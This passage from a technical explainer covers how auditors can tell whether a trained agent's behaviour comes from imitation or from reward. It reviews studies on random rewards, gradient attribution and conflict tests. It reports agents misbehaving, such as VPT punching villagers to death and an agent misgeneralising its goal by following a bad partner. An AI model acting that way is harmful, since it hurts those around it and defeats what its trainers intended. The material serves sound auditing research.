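Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test the model had not already seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that much of the apparent improvement came from adapting to the format of the prompt. Training raised the model's accuracy only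 to about what the untrained model achieved without that format.

Chen and colleagues object to the memorisation explanation because a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger model also gained from random rewards. But they acknowledge that both its base model and the stronger model show signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so this gain is weak evidence against memorisation. Gains on newly generated problems, described below, are stronger evidence that memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

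Chen and colleagues instead emphasise the model's strength. If c of 16 sampled answers are correct, replacing a correct reward with coin tosses reduces the push towards correct answers by c(16 − c)/16 units on average. The reduction is 4 units when 8 answers are correct and 3 when 12 are, so it is smaller for the stronger model, but it is also 3 when only 4 are correct. They add that, for stronger models, a smaller part of the reduction comes from rewarding wrong answers.

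Even so, the remaining push towards correct answers averages zero for every model. Their formula can explain why noise harms some models less than others, but not why it helps any of them. Their experiments do support the idea that a model's strength matters. On harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while two stronger models improved at first.

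### Identical answers and coin tosses, different results

A stronger model also produces better answers to learn from, so its advantage could come from those answers or from how it responds to them. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated these two effects. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one after 5 billion more tokens (words or word fragments) of curated, task-focused text. Each checkpoint produced a set of answers to newly generated arithmetic problems. The researchers trained both checkpoints on each set, with identical random rewards, in 16 paired runs.

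| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Initial accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from either set of answers. Within each set, both checkpoints learned from the same answers and the same coin tosses, so the difference must come from what their weights already contained. Both checkpoints also gained more on average from the later one's answers.

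Mao and colleagues trained another checkpoint on questions made of random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs when they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but never exceeded 23% when they removed it. The instruction contained no mathematics, but it apparently prompted the model to use what it had learned in pretraining, and some random updates then strengthened that behaviour.

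The range of training questions may also matter. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied user requests. Training on the mathematics problems reproduced the gain, while training on the varied requests barely improved the score on one mathematics test and lowered it on another. The smaller set also repeated each question far more often, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of range from that of repetition.

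Clay and colleagues argue that random rewards on a narrow set of questions make a model more certain of the answers it already favours, which helps if those answers are mostly right. One of their results is hard to reconcile with this. A version of OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on grade-school mathematics after training with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, while its scores in other subjects dropped by only two or three points. The model was mostly right at the start, so both this argument and Chen and colleagues' emphasis on the model's strength would lead us to expect a gain. Perhaps the training problems were much harder for the model than the test problems.

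*Checking the Checkers* calls the dispute open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible. Random rewards had very different effects depending on what the model had learned before, so an auditor can't assume that a result from one pretrained or cloned policy will hold for another.

### A robot arm and an agent that rereads its attempts

The same control can mislead engineers who measure its results badly. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put objects on a plate. Their starting policy, cloned from demonstrations, succeeded in 26.2% of test attempts. In one early experiment, they replaced the reward with random noise, and success during training peaked at 42%.

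They did not test that policy separately, and they warn against taking a temporary peak as evidence of learning. The peak of a fluctuating curve overstates typical performance, and training success may differ from test success because the robot samples its actions during training but always takes its most probable action in tests. An early version of their real reward had left test success at about 25%. If they had seen a 42% peak with that reward, they might easily have credited the reward.

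Some agents improve without any change to their weights by reading a record of their earlier attempts and scores before trying again. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, flipped, randomised or removed the scores in such records for programming and simulated science tasks. In each case, the agent improved at almost the same rate as with the original scores.

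They then gave six models fixed records of attempts at programming problems. The true scores helped more than both random and flipped scores in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. In 213 combinations, the record didn't help at all. They counted ties as evidence that the scores made no difference, so an effect could not show up on a problem that a model always solved.

The agents mostly seemed to imitate their own past attempts. 16.3% of one model's programs matched an attempt in the record when the model wasn't shown the record, compared with 34.3% when it was shown the attempts without scores. An auditor should therefore treat the record as another set of demonstrations, even if the developers describe its use as reinforcement learning.

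The scores can matter more in other designs. *TR-ICRL* (2026) reports that a Qwen model did worse with false reward messages than with real ones, but still better than without the method. The false messages may have helped on hard questions, where being told it was wrong led the model to reconsider.

### Comparing behaviour as well as scores

If an agent improves when its reward is noise, it did not need the reward's content to make that gain. The real reward could still have led to different behaviour. After 150 steps, Shao and colleagues' model had the following results on MATH-500.

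| Training | Accuracy | Answers with code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 65% |
| Random reward | 65% | 82% |
| Correct reward | 78% | 47% |

Both rewards raised accuracy, but they changed the model's use of code in opposite directions. Under the correct reward, code use rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. An auditor who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the correct reward had the same effect as the random one, only larger. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a similar difference on logic puzzles, where correct rewards made a Qwen model use less code and random rewards did not significantly change its code use.

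In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, one model used the scores in its record of past attempts, even though they had little effect on how many problems it solved. It repeated the best attempt in the record 3.0% of the time when that attempt had its true score, but 1.6% of the time when the researchers flipped the score.

The choice of test also affects how important the reward's content appears. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after the models' training data was collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. An auditor who used only MATH-500 would have thought the reward's content mattered much less.

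Rewarding correct answers gained 7.7 points more on MATH-500 than random rewards did. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, argues that this difference still mixes two effects, because rewarding a model's most common answer can help even when nobody knows the correct one. Gao's numbers come mostly from a simulator in which random rewards do nothing, so they are weak evidence about real models. But the argument applies to Shao and colleagues' results, where rewarding the most common answer gained 5.7 points more than random rewards, and rewarding the correct answer added only another 2.0.

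The untrained model also needs to be tested with a prompt that suits it. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same researchers report that prompting Qwen2.5-Math-7B with meaningless placeholder text improved its performance by 19.4% without any training. Much of an apparent training gain may therefore disappear if engineers first look for a better prompt for the original model.

Running the control once is not enough. Mao and colleagues trained one checkpoint with random rewards eight times, and four of the runs rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 78%. Across 12 checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. An auditor should ask for every run, including those that got worse.

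The engineers must also keep the real reward out of the rest of the procedure. Mao and colleagues prove that a random reward gives the model no information about which answers are correct, but only if no other training decision depends on correctness. If engineers stop training when the test score peaks, or keep only questions that the model sometimes solves, they give the model some of that information.

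For a game agent such as VPT, engineers could start from the same clone, keep the KL anchor, and assign each game's total reward at random. In theory, the clone would then be the best policy under the anchor, because no action would earn more than another on average. If the agent still made more tools than the clone, the auditor would know that the training procedure could strengthen this habit without a reward for tools. With AlphaStar, randomising the match results would also change which opponents the league produced, so engineers would need to train against the same fixed set of opponents with both real and random results.

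Imitation may have been essential even if random rewards produce no gain. Near the end of general pretraining, OLMo-2 gained an average of 4.3 points from random rewards and 79.5 from correct ones. A much earlier checkpoint gained only 0.4 points from correct rewards. The later checkpoint's large gain therefore depended on both the content of the reward and what the model had learned from text. Testing random rewards on that checkpoint alone would have shown only that the reward's content mattered.

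## Tracing a behaviour to training steps without retraining

Removing the demonstrations and randomising the reward both require engineers to train the agent again, which may be too expensive. If the engineers kept records of the original run, an auditor can instead estimate how much each update changed a behaviour, and how much of that change came from the reward and how much from imitation. Retraining is still the standard for judging these estimates, which have come close to its results in some supervised training but not yet in reinforcement learning.

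### A ledger with two columns

Suppose each update is a weighted sum of two gradients, as it was for Nair and colleagues' robot arm. The reward gradient g_R is the direction of change in the network's weights that raises expected reward fastest. The imitation gradient g_I is the direction that lowers the imitation loss fastest. If θ stands for the weights, and a and b combine the learning rate with the weight on each signal, then step t changes the network by

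θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = a g_R + b g_I.

Let f be any behaviour that engineers can calculate from the weights, such as the probability of slowing down at the school, and let ∇f be its slope. For a small step,

f(θₜ₊₁) − f(θₜ) ≈ a ∇f·g_R + b ∇f·g_I.

The two terms on the right are the step's reward entry and imitation entry. When we add up the left side over all steps, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total change in f over training. Engineers can therefore log both entries at each step and sum each separately, and the two totals will add up to roughly that change.

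*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used this derivation to divide a change among training examples rather than training signals. *LCA* (2019) divides it among individual network weights. Garima and colleagues also checked the approximation on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes at each step.

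If engineers saved only occasional checkpoints, they can compute the gradients at those checkpoints and use them to approximate the gradients at nearby steps. Computing the reward gradient would require running each checkpoint to collect new experience. Garima and colleagues found a checkpoint from the middle of training more informative than the last one, because gradients are small once learning has levelled off.

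For example, suppose a robot can cross a footbridge, which earns a reward of 10, or stay on the road, which earns 0. The couriers always crossed, but the untrained robot crosses 1% of the time. Its policy has a single weight, the log odds of crossing. If we also measure behaviour by the log odds, the entries are exact. With a = b = 1 and a probability p of crossing, the reward entry is 10p(1 − p) and the imitation entry is 1 − p.

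| Step | Probability of crossing before the step | Reward entry | Imitation entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.099 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 0.283 | 0.971 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 0.861 | 0.905 |
| Total | | 1.243 | 2.866 |

After three steps, the robot crosses 38% of the time, and the reward column holds 30% of the increase in log odds.

The entries would be less accurate if engineers measured the probability itself. For the third step, engineers would predict a rise of 15 percentage points instead of the actual 29, because the slope changes a lot during such a large step.

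### Why the totals are not contributions

If the engineers retrain the robot without the couriers, three steps of reward training raise the log odds by only 0.33, and the robot crosses 1.4% of the time. Imitation therefore contributes 4.11 − 0.33 = 3.78, not the 2.87 in the ledger. About three quarters of the reward column's total arose only because imitation had already made the robot cross more often.

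Real training makes this problem worse, because the robot has to estimate the reward gradient from its own trips. If it crosses on 1% of trips, a batch of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no crossings, and the reward entry is then zero. Imitation affects both the weights at which training computes the reward gradient and the trips it uses to estimate it.

The ledger is still an accurate account of how this particular robot learned. Garima and colleagues argue that retraining can be the less useful comparison, because deleting one of two near-identical examples may change nothing even though the pair had an influence. But an auditor can't use the ledger's totals to determine what the robot would do without the couriers.

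In some methods, the reward column necessarily includes some imitation. In DQfD, the margin loss shifts the learned values that the TD losses use as targets. *A Note on Hybrid Online Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for LLMs* (2025) splits the gradient of a mixed objective into an imitation term for the current word and a term for everything that follows. The second term includes both the task reward and the imitation penalties on all later words, so engineers would have to split it again before logging it.

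The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, also makes tracing harder. Many optimisers use *momentum*, a running average of past gradients. With a typical setting of 0.9, an imitation gradient still has 35% of its original weight in the average ten steps later, even if the engineers have since switched imitation off. They can handle this by keeping a separate running average for each signal.

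Adam, which is used to train many modern networks, also divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which depends on both signals. Suppose that, at the first step, the reward gradient for some weight is 3 and the imitation gradient is 1. Adam divides their sum by 4, so the ledger entries are 0.75 for reward and 0.25 for imitation. Without imitation, Adam would divide 3 by 3 and make the same update, so imitation contributed nothing at this step despite its ledger entry of 0.25.

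*A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) shows how much momentum can matter. The researchers trained language models to classify the sentiment of short texts and then the topics of news stories, and tracked how far the models stopped giving the old sentiment answers. In all 13 runs they replayed step by step, the past gradients stored in momentum on balance pushed the models away from the old answers, while the current gradients pushed them back. The push away came mainly from gradients stored earlier in the news task, while more recent ones tended to preserve the old answers.

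They also kept a third column for the difference between the predicted and actual change in the loss they were tracking. In one run, the predicted changes added up to a fall of 0.46, but the loss rose by 0.14. Without the third column, they would have got the direction of the change wrong.

### Following each step's effect to the end of training

A better estimate must include each step's effect on later steps. In the footbridge example, a small increase in log odds before the second step grows by a factor of 1.24 during that step and by a further factor of 1.61 during the third. Multiplying each imitation entry by the growth that follows it raises imitation's total from 2.87 to 4.44. This is closer to the true value of 3.78 but too high, because the growth factors hold only for small changes and removing the couriers is a large change.

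*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to whole stages of training, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. It defines a stage's effect using *potential outcomes*, a standard framework for cause and effect. Y(1) measures the finished model's behaviour when the stage took place, and Y(0) is the same measure if training had skipped every update in that stage and run the other stages as usual. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Engineers observe Y(1) but have to estimate Y(0).

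The method starts with the change each update made to the weights and momentum, then carries both changes forward through every later step. For a single weight without momentum, each later step multiplies the change by 1 − η(H + λ), where η is the learning rate, H is the curvature of the loss and λ is the strength of *weight decay*, which pulls weights towards zero. With η = 0.1, H = 2 and no weight decay, 11% of the change remains after ten steps. If H is −2 instead, the change grows to about six times its original size. When training uses momentum, the method tracks the changes in both the weight and its momentum, because a change in momentum alters the next change in the weight. The method then adds up the results for every update in a stage to estimate the stage's effect.

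Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers by retraining them with stages skipped. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and actual effects across test examples.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Photographs of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
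| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

These results are encouraging, but a correlation shows only that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects. Estimates that were all half the true size could still have a correlation of 1.

The method has several limits for agents that learn from both demonstrations and reward. The theoretical bound on its error grows exponentially with the number of steps after a stage begins, so it is usually loosest for imitation, which tends to come first. The method covers ordinary gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, but not Adam. It also assumes that later stages would have used the same data, but an agent that skipped cloning would collect different experience. It can't isolate the effect of a KL anchor, because skipping the steps in which the anchor was active would also skip the reward training in those steps.

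Attribution estimates can be much less accurate when their formulas assume a different optimiser from the one used in training. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effects of individual training examples on models trained with a version of Adam. For the language model GPT-2, estimates that assumed ordinary gradient descent had a correlation of 0.37 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.73 for estimates based on the actual optimiser. Accuracy also fell as the learning rate rose. For a version of Llama, the better estimates' correlation fell from 0.67 at the lowest rate tested to 0.28 at the highest. The paper did not test reinforcement learning.

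Engineers also have to plan for such an analysis before training, because it uses gradients and optimiser states recorded throughout the run. Recording them made Zhang and colleagues' small image models take three to six times as long to train, but added only 10–20% to the training time when they fine-tuned a small part of a language model.

An auditor who has only the checkpoints from the end of each stage can still subtract one set of weights from another. *GRRR* (2026) did this for language models trained first on demonstrations and then on reward, and found that supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the total change in weights. Reward training may still have had a large effect on behaviour, because even a small change in the weights can do so. The two stages also changed the weights in nearly unrelated directions, while supervised and reward training run separately from the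 same starting model produced more similar changes. The change made during reward training therefore depends on whether imitation came first.

### When the agent collects its own data

In reinforcement learning, an update also changes which situations the agent will learn from next. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by tracing influence only within one round of training, when the data are fixed. They acknowledge that their scores don't clearly correspond to what would happen if an experience were removed.

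*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows an experience's influence across rounds, through both later updates and later data collection. In a simulated moon-landing task, some experiences that looked harmful at first proved helpful over a longer period. On two simulated walking tasks, the method's scores correlated with the results of retraining at 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method like the simple ledger. This is a clear improvement, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

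Including the effect on data collection barely changed these correlations. But the test covered only two rounds of training, and Liu and colleagues warn that the result may not hold elsewhere. VPT could hardly collect a wooden log in Minecraft without imitation, so demonstrations probably have a large effect on the experience of an agent like that.

Scores this weak can still help improve training. Liu and colleagues discarded the experiences with the worst scores and needed 43% less experience, on average, to reach a given performance. An auditor should not take such a gain as evidence that the scores correctly identify the source of a behaviour.

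### BehaviorTrace: a behaviour with a known cause

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution methods on a behaviour whose cause was known. A small language model first learned from ten demonstrations to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". It then went through 1,000 steps of reward training with GRPO. During the first 200 steps, about half of its answers could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT". The methods had to identify the answers that received the bonus. Nautiyal released the test as a tool called BehaviorTrace.

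Retraining in a closely matched earlier experiment confirmed the cause. Removing the rewarded answers made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of random answers had no effect. But in one run the model still showed the behaviour about 65% of the time after the removal, probably because of the ten demonstrations. An auditor who traced only the reward training would have missed a large part of where the behaviour came from.

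Nautiyal ranked the training steps by how closely their gradients matched the planted behaviour. As a control, he also ranked them by gradient size alone. The table shows the share of the top-ranked answers that had received the bonus.

| Run | Chance | Best targeted method | Gradient size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 40.4% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 39.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 42.1% | 38.5% |

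Gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance, and slightly better than the best targeted method in two of the three runs. This is because GRPO learns only when the answers to a question receive different rewards. The bonus created such differences, so the steps with bonuses tended to have larger gradients. Among the early steps in which the model was learning, no method did noticeably better than chance.

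Nautiyal then compared individual answers newly sampled from a saved checkpoint. At first, the probability the model assigned to each answer identified the behaviour at least as well as the gradient methods did. By this stage the model nearly always produced "QZXBT", so an answer without it was improbable. After correcting for this, he measured how often each method ranked an answer with the behaviour above one without it, where chance is 0.50.

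| Run | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The better method changed from run to run. When Nautiyal sampled new answers from the second run's checkpoint, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is not clearly better than chance.

In all three runs, the gradient for the word "QZXBT" itself pointed in a similar direction to a target built from the model's real answers. The many other words in a long answer probably mask this similarity. Tracing a delivery robot's decision at one corner may therefore work better than tracing a whole trip. These results come from a single small model and an artificial behaviour, so they show how attribution can fail but not how often it does.

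### What to demand before believing a trace

Nautiyal turns these findings into a checklist. Together with the other studies, it suggests that an auditor should ask for the following:

- The ledger's entries and the unexplained remainder, compared with the measured change in behaviour.
- A ranking by gradient size alone, and another by how probable the agent already found each action. A targeted method should clearly beat both.
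- The best score that the method could have achieved. When all the answers in a step share one gradient, no method can tell them apart.
- Proof that the recorded gradients include the relevant weights. An early version of Nautiyal's own software recorded only the first 65,536, which left out those for "QZXBT".
- A target built from situations in which the behaviour really occurs. When Nautiyal put "QZXBT" at the start of an artificial reply instead, the match disappeared or even reversed.
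- Results from several training runs, with several samples from each.
- At least one small retraining test, in which engineers remove the steps or examples with the highest scores and, for comparison, an equal number chosen at random.

No one appears to have tested whether these methods can separate imitation from reward when both act in the same update. Hu and colleagues came closest. They trained a language model to be less toxic using a reward and a KL anchor, but scored the model's responses rather than the two signals. Nautiyal used demonstrations before the reward training, which had no KL penalty. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse the gradients of a reward and a KL penalty separately, but they do this to argue mathematically how models learn to correct themselves and don't test attribution.

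Engineers could run the missing test on a small agent by planting one harmless habit through the demonstrations and another through a small reward bonus, then checking whether the ledger attributes each habit to the right signal. A third habit should need both signals, like crossing the footbridge. Retraining without each signal in turn would then show how far the ledger's totals are from the true contributions.

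## Testing the finished agent where habit and reward disagree

Retraining and tracing both need help from the engineers who trained the agent. An auditor who can only run the finished agent can use a *conflict test* instead. The auditor puts the agent in situations where the demonstrators' usual action differs from the best-rewarded one, and counts how often the agent takes each action.

Psychologists test animals in a similar way. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a version in which a rat learns an action that earns food. The experimenter then feeds the rat until it is full and checks whether it keeps performing the action when no food follows. The rat should stop if it was acting to get the food and continue if it was acting from habit.

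The rat learned its habit from reward, and an agent can too. An agent that sticks to an old action when another would earn more may therefore not have learned it from demonstrations. To find out where the habit came from, the auditor also needs the reference policy.

### Setting up the conflict

Suppose the couriers nearly always took Mill Street, and the auditor wants to know whether the finished robot follows their habit or the reward. The test has four steps.

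1. **Find candidate situations.** The auditor can search the recordings for demonstrated actions that earned little, or look for situations where the robot's action probabilities differ most from the reference policy's. The auditor can also create a conflict, for example by putting a roadworks barrier across Mill Street. The robot must be able to see the difference. Editing the reward code would change nothing, because a finished agent doesn't read it.
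2. **Check both predictions.** For the habit, the auditor looks up what couriers did in similar situations. For the reward, the auditor makes the robot take each street many times, lets it finish the trip by itself, and averages the reward.
3. **Run many episodes, with and without the conflict.** If the robot often gets lost even when both streets are open, its choice at the barrier means little. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) applies this rule to robots that follow written instructions. It pairs each instruction that conflicts with the scene with a matching one that fits, and counts a failure as a refusal only if the robot can do the matching task and visibly stops pursuing the original one.
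4. **Run the frozen reference policy in the same situations.** Its choices show what the agent would have done before reward training.

| Reference policy | Finished robot | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Street | Mill Street | The habit came before reward training and survived it |
| Mill Street | Canal Street | Reward training overrode the habit |
| Canal Street | Mill Street | Reward training produced the habit |
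| Canal Street | Canal Street | The cloned policy already favoured the better street, so there was no conflict |

Another explanation for the first row is that the robot never learned what a barrier means. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses an experiment with the same ambiguity in people. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for rewards that they knew had become worthless, but they also knew less than healthy participants about which response earned which reward. The cause could therefore have been a strong habit or weak knowledge.

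An auditor can test the robot's knowledge separately by placing barriers at corners where the couriers had no preference. If the robot avoids those barriers but drives up to the one on Mill Street, ignorance is a poor explanation for what it does there. Schulz and Scheuber propose a machine version of the experiment and warn that behaviour alone "constrains little", because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways.

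### VPT with a diamond, four logs and a villager

In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested VPT in several unusual situations after its reward training. They ask readers to treat the results "as anecdotes and not as proof of some mechanism of behavior". None of the three results yet separates the effects of imitation from those of reward.

In the first situation, the agent started with an iron pickaxe in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. A diamond earns about 20 times the reward of a log. The agent went for the tree in one run and the ore in the next. Based on only these two runs, the true rate of choosing the tree could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

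The conflict is also weaker than it looks from the rewards alone, because the agent can collect both the log and the diamond. Chopping one log takes about 60 steps, and with VPT's discount factor that delay lowers the diamond's value from 2.67 to 2.51. Starting with the tree is a serious mistake only if the agent then fails to return to the ore.

The demonstrators may not have chosen the tree either, since a player who already has an iron pickaxe would probably mine the diamond. VPT usually starts a game by chopping wood, as human players do, but it also gets reward for collecting logs, so we can't assume that it learned this opening from imitation alone. The test therefore compares the agent's usual opening with a larger reward.

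In the second situation, Jucys and colleagues gave the agent four logs at the start, enough to make a crafting table. On the first try, the agent opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees. The team wanted to record this on video, but more than 500 episodes passed before it happened again. In most of those episodes, the agent crafted with the logs and continued with the task.

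Dropping the logs returns the agent to the familiar start of a game, but we can't tell from this whether habit overrode the reward, because the agent learned to begin by collecting wood from both human play and the reward. The drop may also have been a random mistake, since VPT samples each action according to its probabilities. A ten-minute game contains 12,000 actions, so a mistake with a probability of one in six million per action would happen about once in 500 games. Once the logs are gone, looking for trees is sensible.

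The third situation involved villagers, the game's computer-controlled inhabitants. VPT sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves, but stopped when they ran away. Jucys and colleagues then used invisible blocks to hold a villager in brown clothes in place under leaves and logs. VPT punched this villager to death, which takes about 20 punches, in roughly 30% of episodes.

The agent seems to have mistaken the villager for a tree trunk. In one run, it checked its inventory after the attack, as it normally does after chopping a tree, although it had collected nothing. Either kind of training could have caused this mistake. Cloning may have taught the network to recognise trees only crudely, or more than a million games with a reward for logs may have made it more likely to attack anything that looks like a tree. Hitting a villager earns no reward, and few players would confuse one with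 a tree, so neither signal directly encouraged this behaviour.

### The comparison that is missing

Running the agent as it was before reinforcement learning in the same scene would help separate these explanations. Jucys and colleagues report no such comparison. They analysed a single checkpoint and point out that an agent retrained from a different random seed might treat the villager differently.

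In a brief test, STEVE-1, an agent built on VPT that follows written instructions, was told to chop trees in a village and spent several minutes destroying a house. This suggests that such mistakes may be common in related agents, but it doesn't show which stage of training causes them.

Anyone could run the missing comparison, because OpenAI released VPT's weights. The files from Baker and colleagues include the early-game clone and the agent trained from it with rewards, and both networks are the same size. Suppose the final agent kills the villager in 30 of 100 episodes and the clone does so in 15 of another 100. The difference would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. At 15 minutes of processor time per episode, the 200 episodes would take 50 processor-hours.

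The auditor would also need to show both agents a real tree in the same place. The clone might attack the villager less often only because it is worse at walking up to things and holding down the attack button. If it chops the real tree as reliably as the final agent but attacks the villager much less often, reward training contributed to the mistake. If it attacks both as often as the final agent does, the mistake was present before reward training.

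Many auditors won't have the earlier checkpoint. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needed policies from different stages of training a robot arm, but the original team had released only the final one from reinforcement learning, so the researchers had to repeat both the supervised and the reward training. Their agents' success rates were close to the published ones, in some cases higher by at most a percentage point or two. This suggests similar overall skill, but a retrained reference can still differ from the original in its rarer habits.

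### How many episodes a rare habit needs

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If it occurs once in 500 episodes on average, running 500 episodes gives a 63% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance requires log(0.05)/log(0.998), or about 1,500 episodes.

The same formula applies when a behaviour never appears in testing. A behaviour with a rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 episodes, so after 300 clean episodes, the true rate could still be near 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean episodes gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate.

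| Episodes without the behaviour | Highest rate still plausible | Processor-hours for VPT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 25 |
| 300 | 1% | 75 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 375 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 750 |

A rate of 1% may still be too high, because a delivery robot that meets the situation 20 times a day would show the behaviour about once every five days.

An auditor who sees a behaviour once learns little about how common it is. If the behaviour first appears in the 500th episode, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 135. The auditor should exclude from the count the sighting that prompted it. Jucys and colleagues saw the agent drop its logs on the first try, which would be a big coincidence if the rate were 1 in 500. But they tried many things and reported the odd results, so a coincidence somewhere is less surprising.

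Comparing two rare rates takes far more computation. Suppose reward training halved a habit's rate from 1 in 250 episodes to 1 in 500. The auditor would need about 12,000 episodes from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, or 6,000 processor-hours in total for agents like VPT.

Starting each episode from a saved game just before the decision saves the time the agent would spend reaching it. The auditor should save games from many different worlds, because repeating one scene thousands of times gives a precise rate for that scene but hardly any information about others.

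### Looking inside the agent

Jucys and colleagues also studied VPT's network, which has 64 *attention heads*, components that determine which of the last 128 frames (about six seconds of play) the network uses. The heads mostly used the last three or four frames and a few important earlier ones, such as the frame after the agent destroyed a block. When the researchers erased the agent's memory at every step, the agent could barely chop one log and never crafted anything.

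To see which parts of the network drive the attack, they recorded a 15-second encounter with the villager and replayed the frames to the agent, switching off each of the 8,192 attention-head outputs in turn. Switching off a single output noticeably changed the action only when the agent was already uncertain, and had almost no effect when the probability of attacking was near 0% or 100%.

This experiment can show which parts of the network influence an action, but not which training signal shaped them. To investigate the training signal, the researchers could feed the same recorded frames to the early-game clone and compare its attack probabilities with the final agent's. This would take a single pass through the frames, but the result would hold only for situations that the final agent reached through its own movements.

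They also tried to stop the attacks by blocking any attack the agent gave less than 99% probability. In a preliminary test, the agent left the villager alone, chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through grass. The filter blocked ordinary actions the task required as well as the harmful one, so we can't tell from this fix whether the attack came from imitation or reward.

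Finding information inside a network doesn't prove that the agent uses it, either. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examines robot policies that take an instruction and a camera image. In one family of models, attention linked to an object's name followed the object when it moved. But instructions can still lead such robots to repeat a movement from their demonstrations instead of reaching for where the object is now.

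### Situations that do not separate the two signals

Some situations are so unusual that neither signal predicts anything. VPT's training games never began with an iron pickaxe, for example, so a strange choice in a game that does may only show that the agent is confused. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) checks for this in a small grid world by calculating whether an agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or like behaviour without one. An agent that reliably walked to the goal's old location was classed as goal-directed, while one that had lost its ability to navigate was not. An auditor can make the same distinction for a robot that ignores a barrier. Driving straight to the couriers' usual stop suggests a habit, while wandering suggests confusion.

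In other situations, the demonstrators were pursuing the reward themselves, so the imitation loss and the reward favour the same action. If an auditor finds AlphaStar copying a sound opening from the won games in its training data, they can't tell which of the two keeps AlphaStar using it.

Ordinary tests often have this problem. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot policy without instructions and found that it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for a policy that received them. The test scenes looked so much like the training scenes that the image alone usually revealed the task. *LA4VLA* (2026) broke this link by keeping the instruction and swapping in an image that went with the opposite movement. The new image could make the robot deviate from the instruction. Both studies compare a demonstrated habit with an instruction rather than a reward, but an auditor can test habit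 against reward in the same way, by separating two cues that always agreed in training.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) put habit and reward in conflict by replacing the demonstrator. An agent received rewards for visiting locations in the right order and penalties for mistakes. During training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. In the test, a new partner visited the locations in a very bad order. The agent kept following, although it could observe its own penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

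The agent learned to follow the demonstrator because following earned rewards, and no imitation loss rewarded it for following. Even a clear preference for the demonstrator's action over the reward can therefore come from reward training, and an auditor who saw only this test might wrongly attribute it to an imitation loss.

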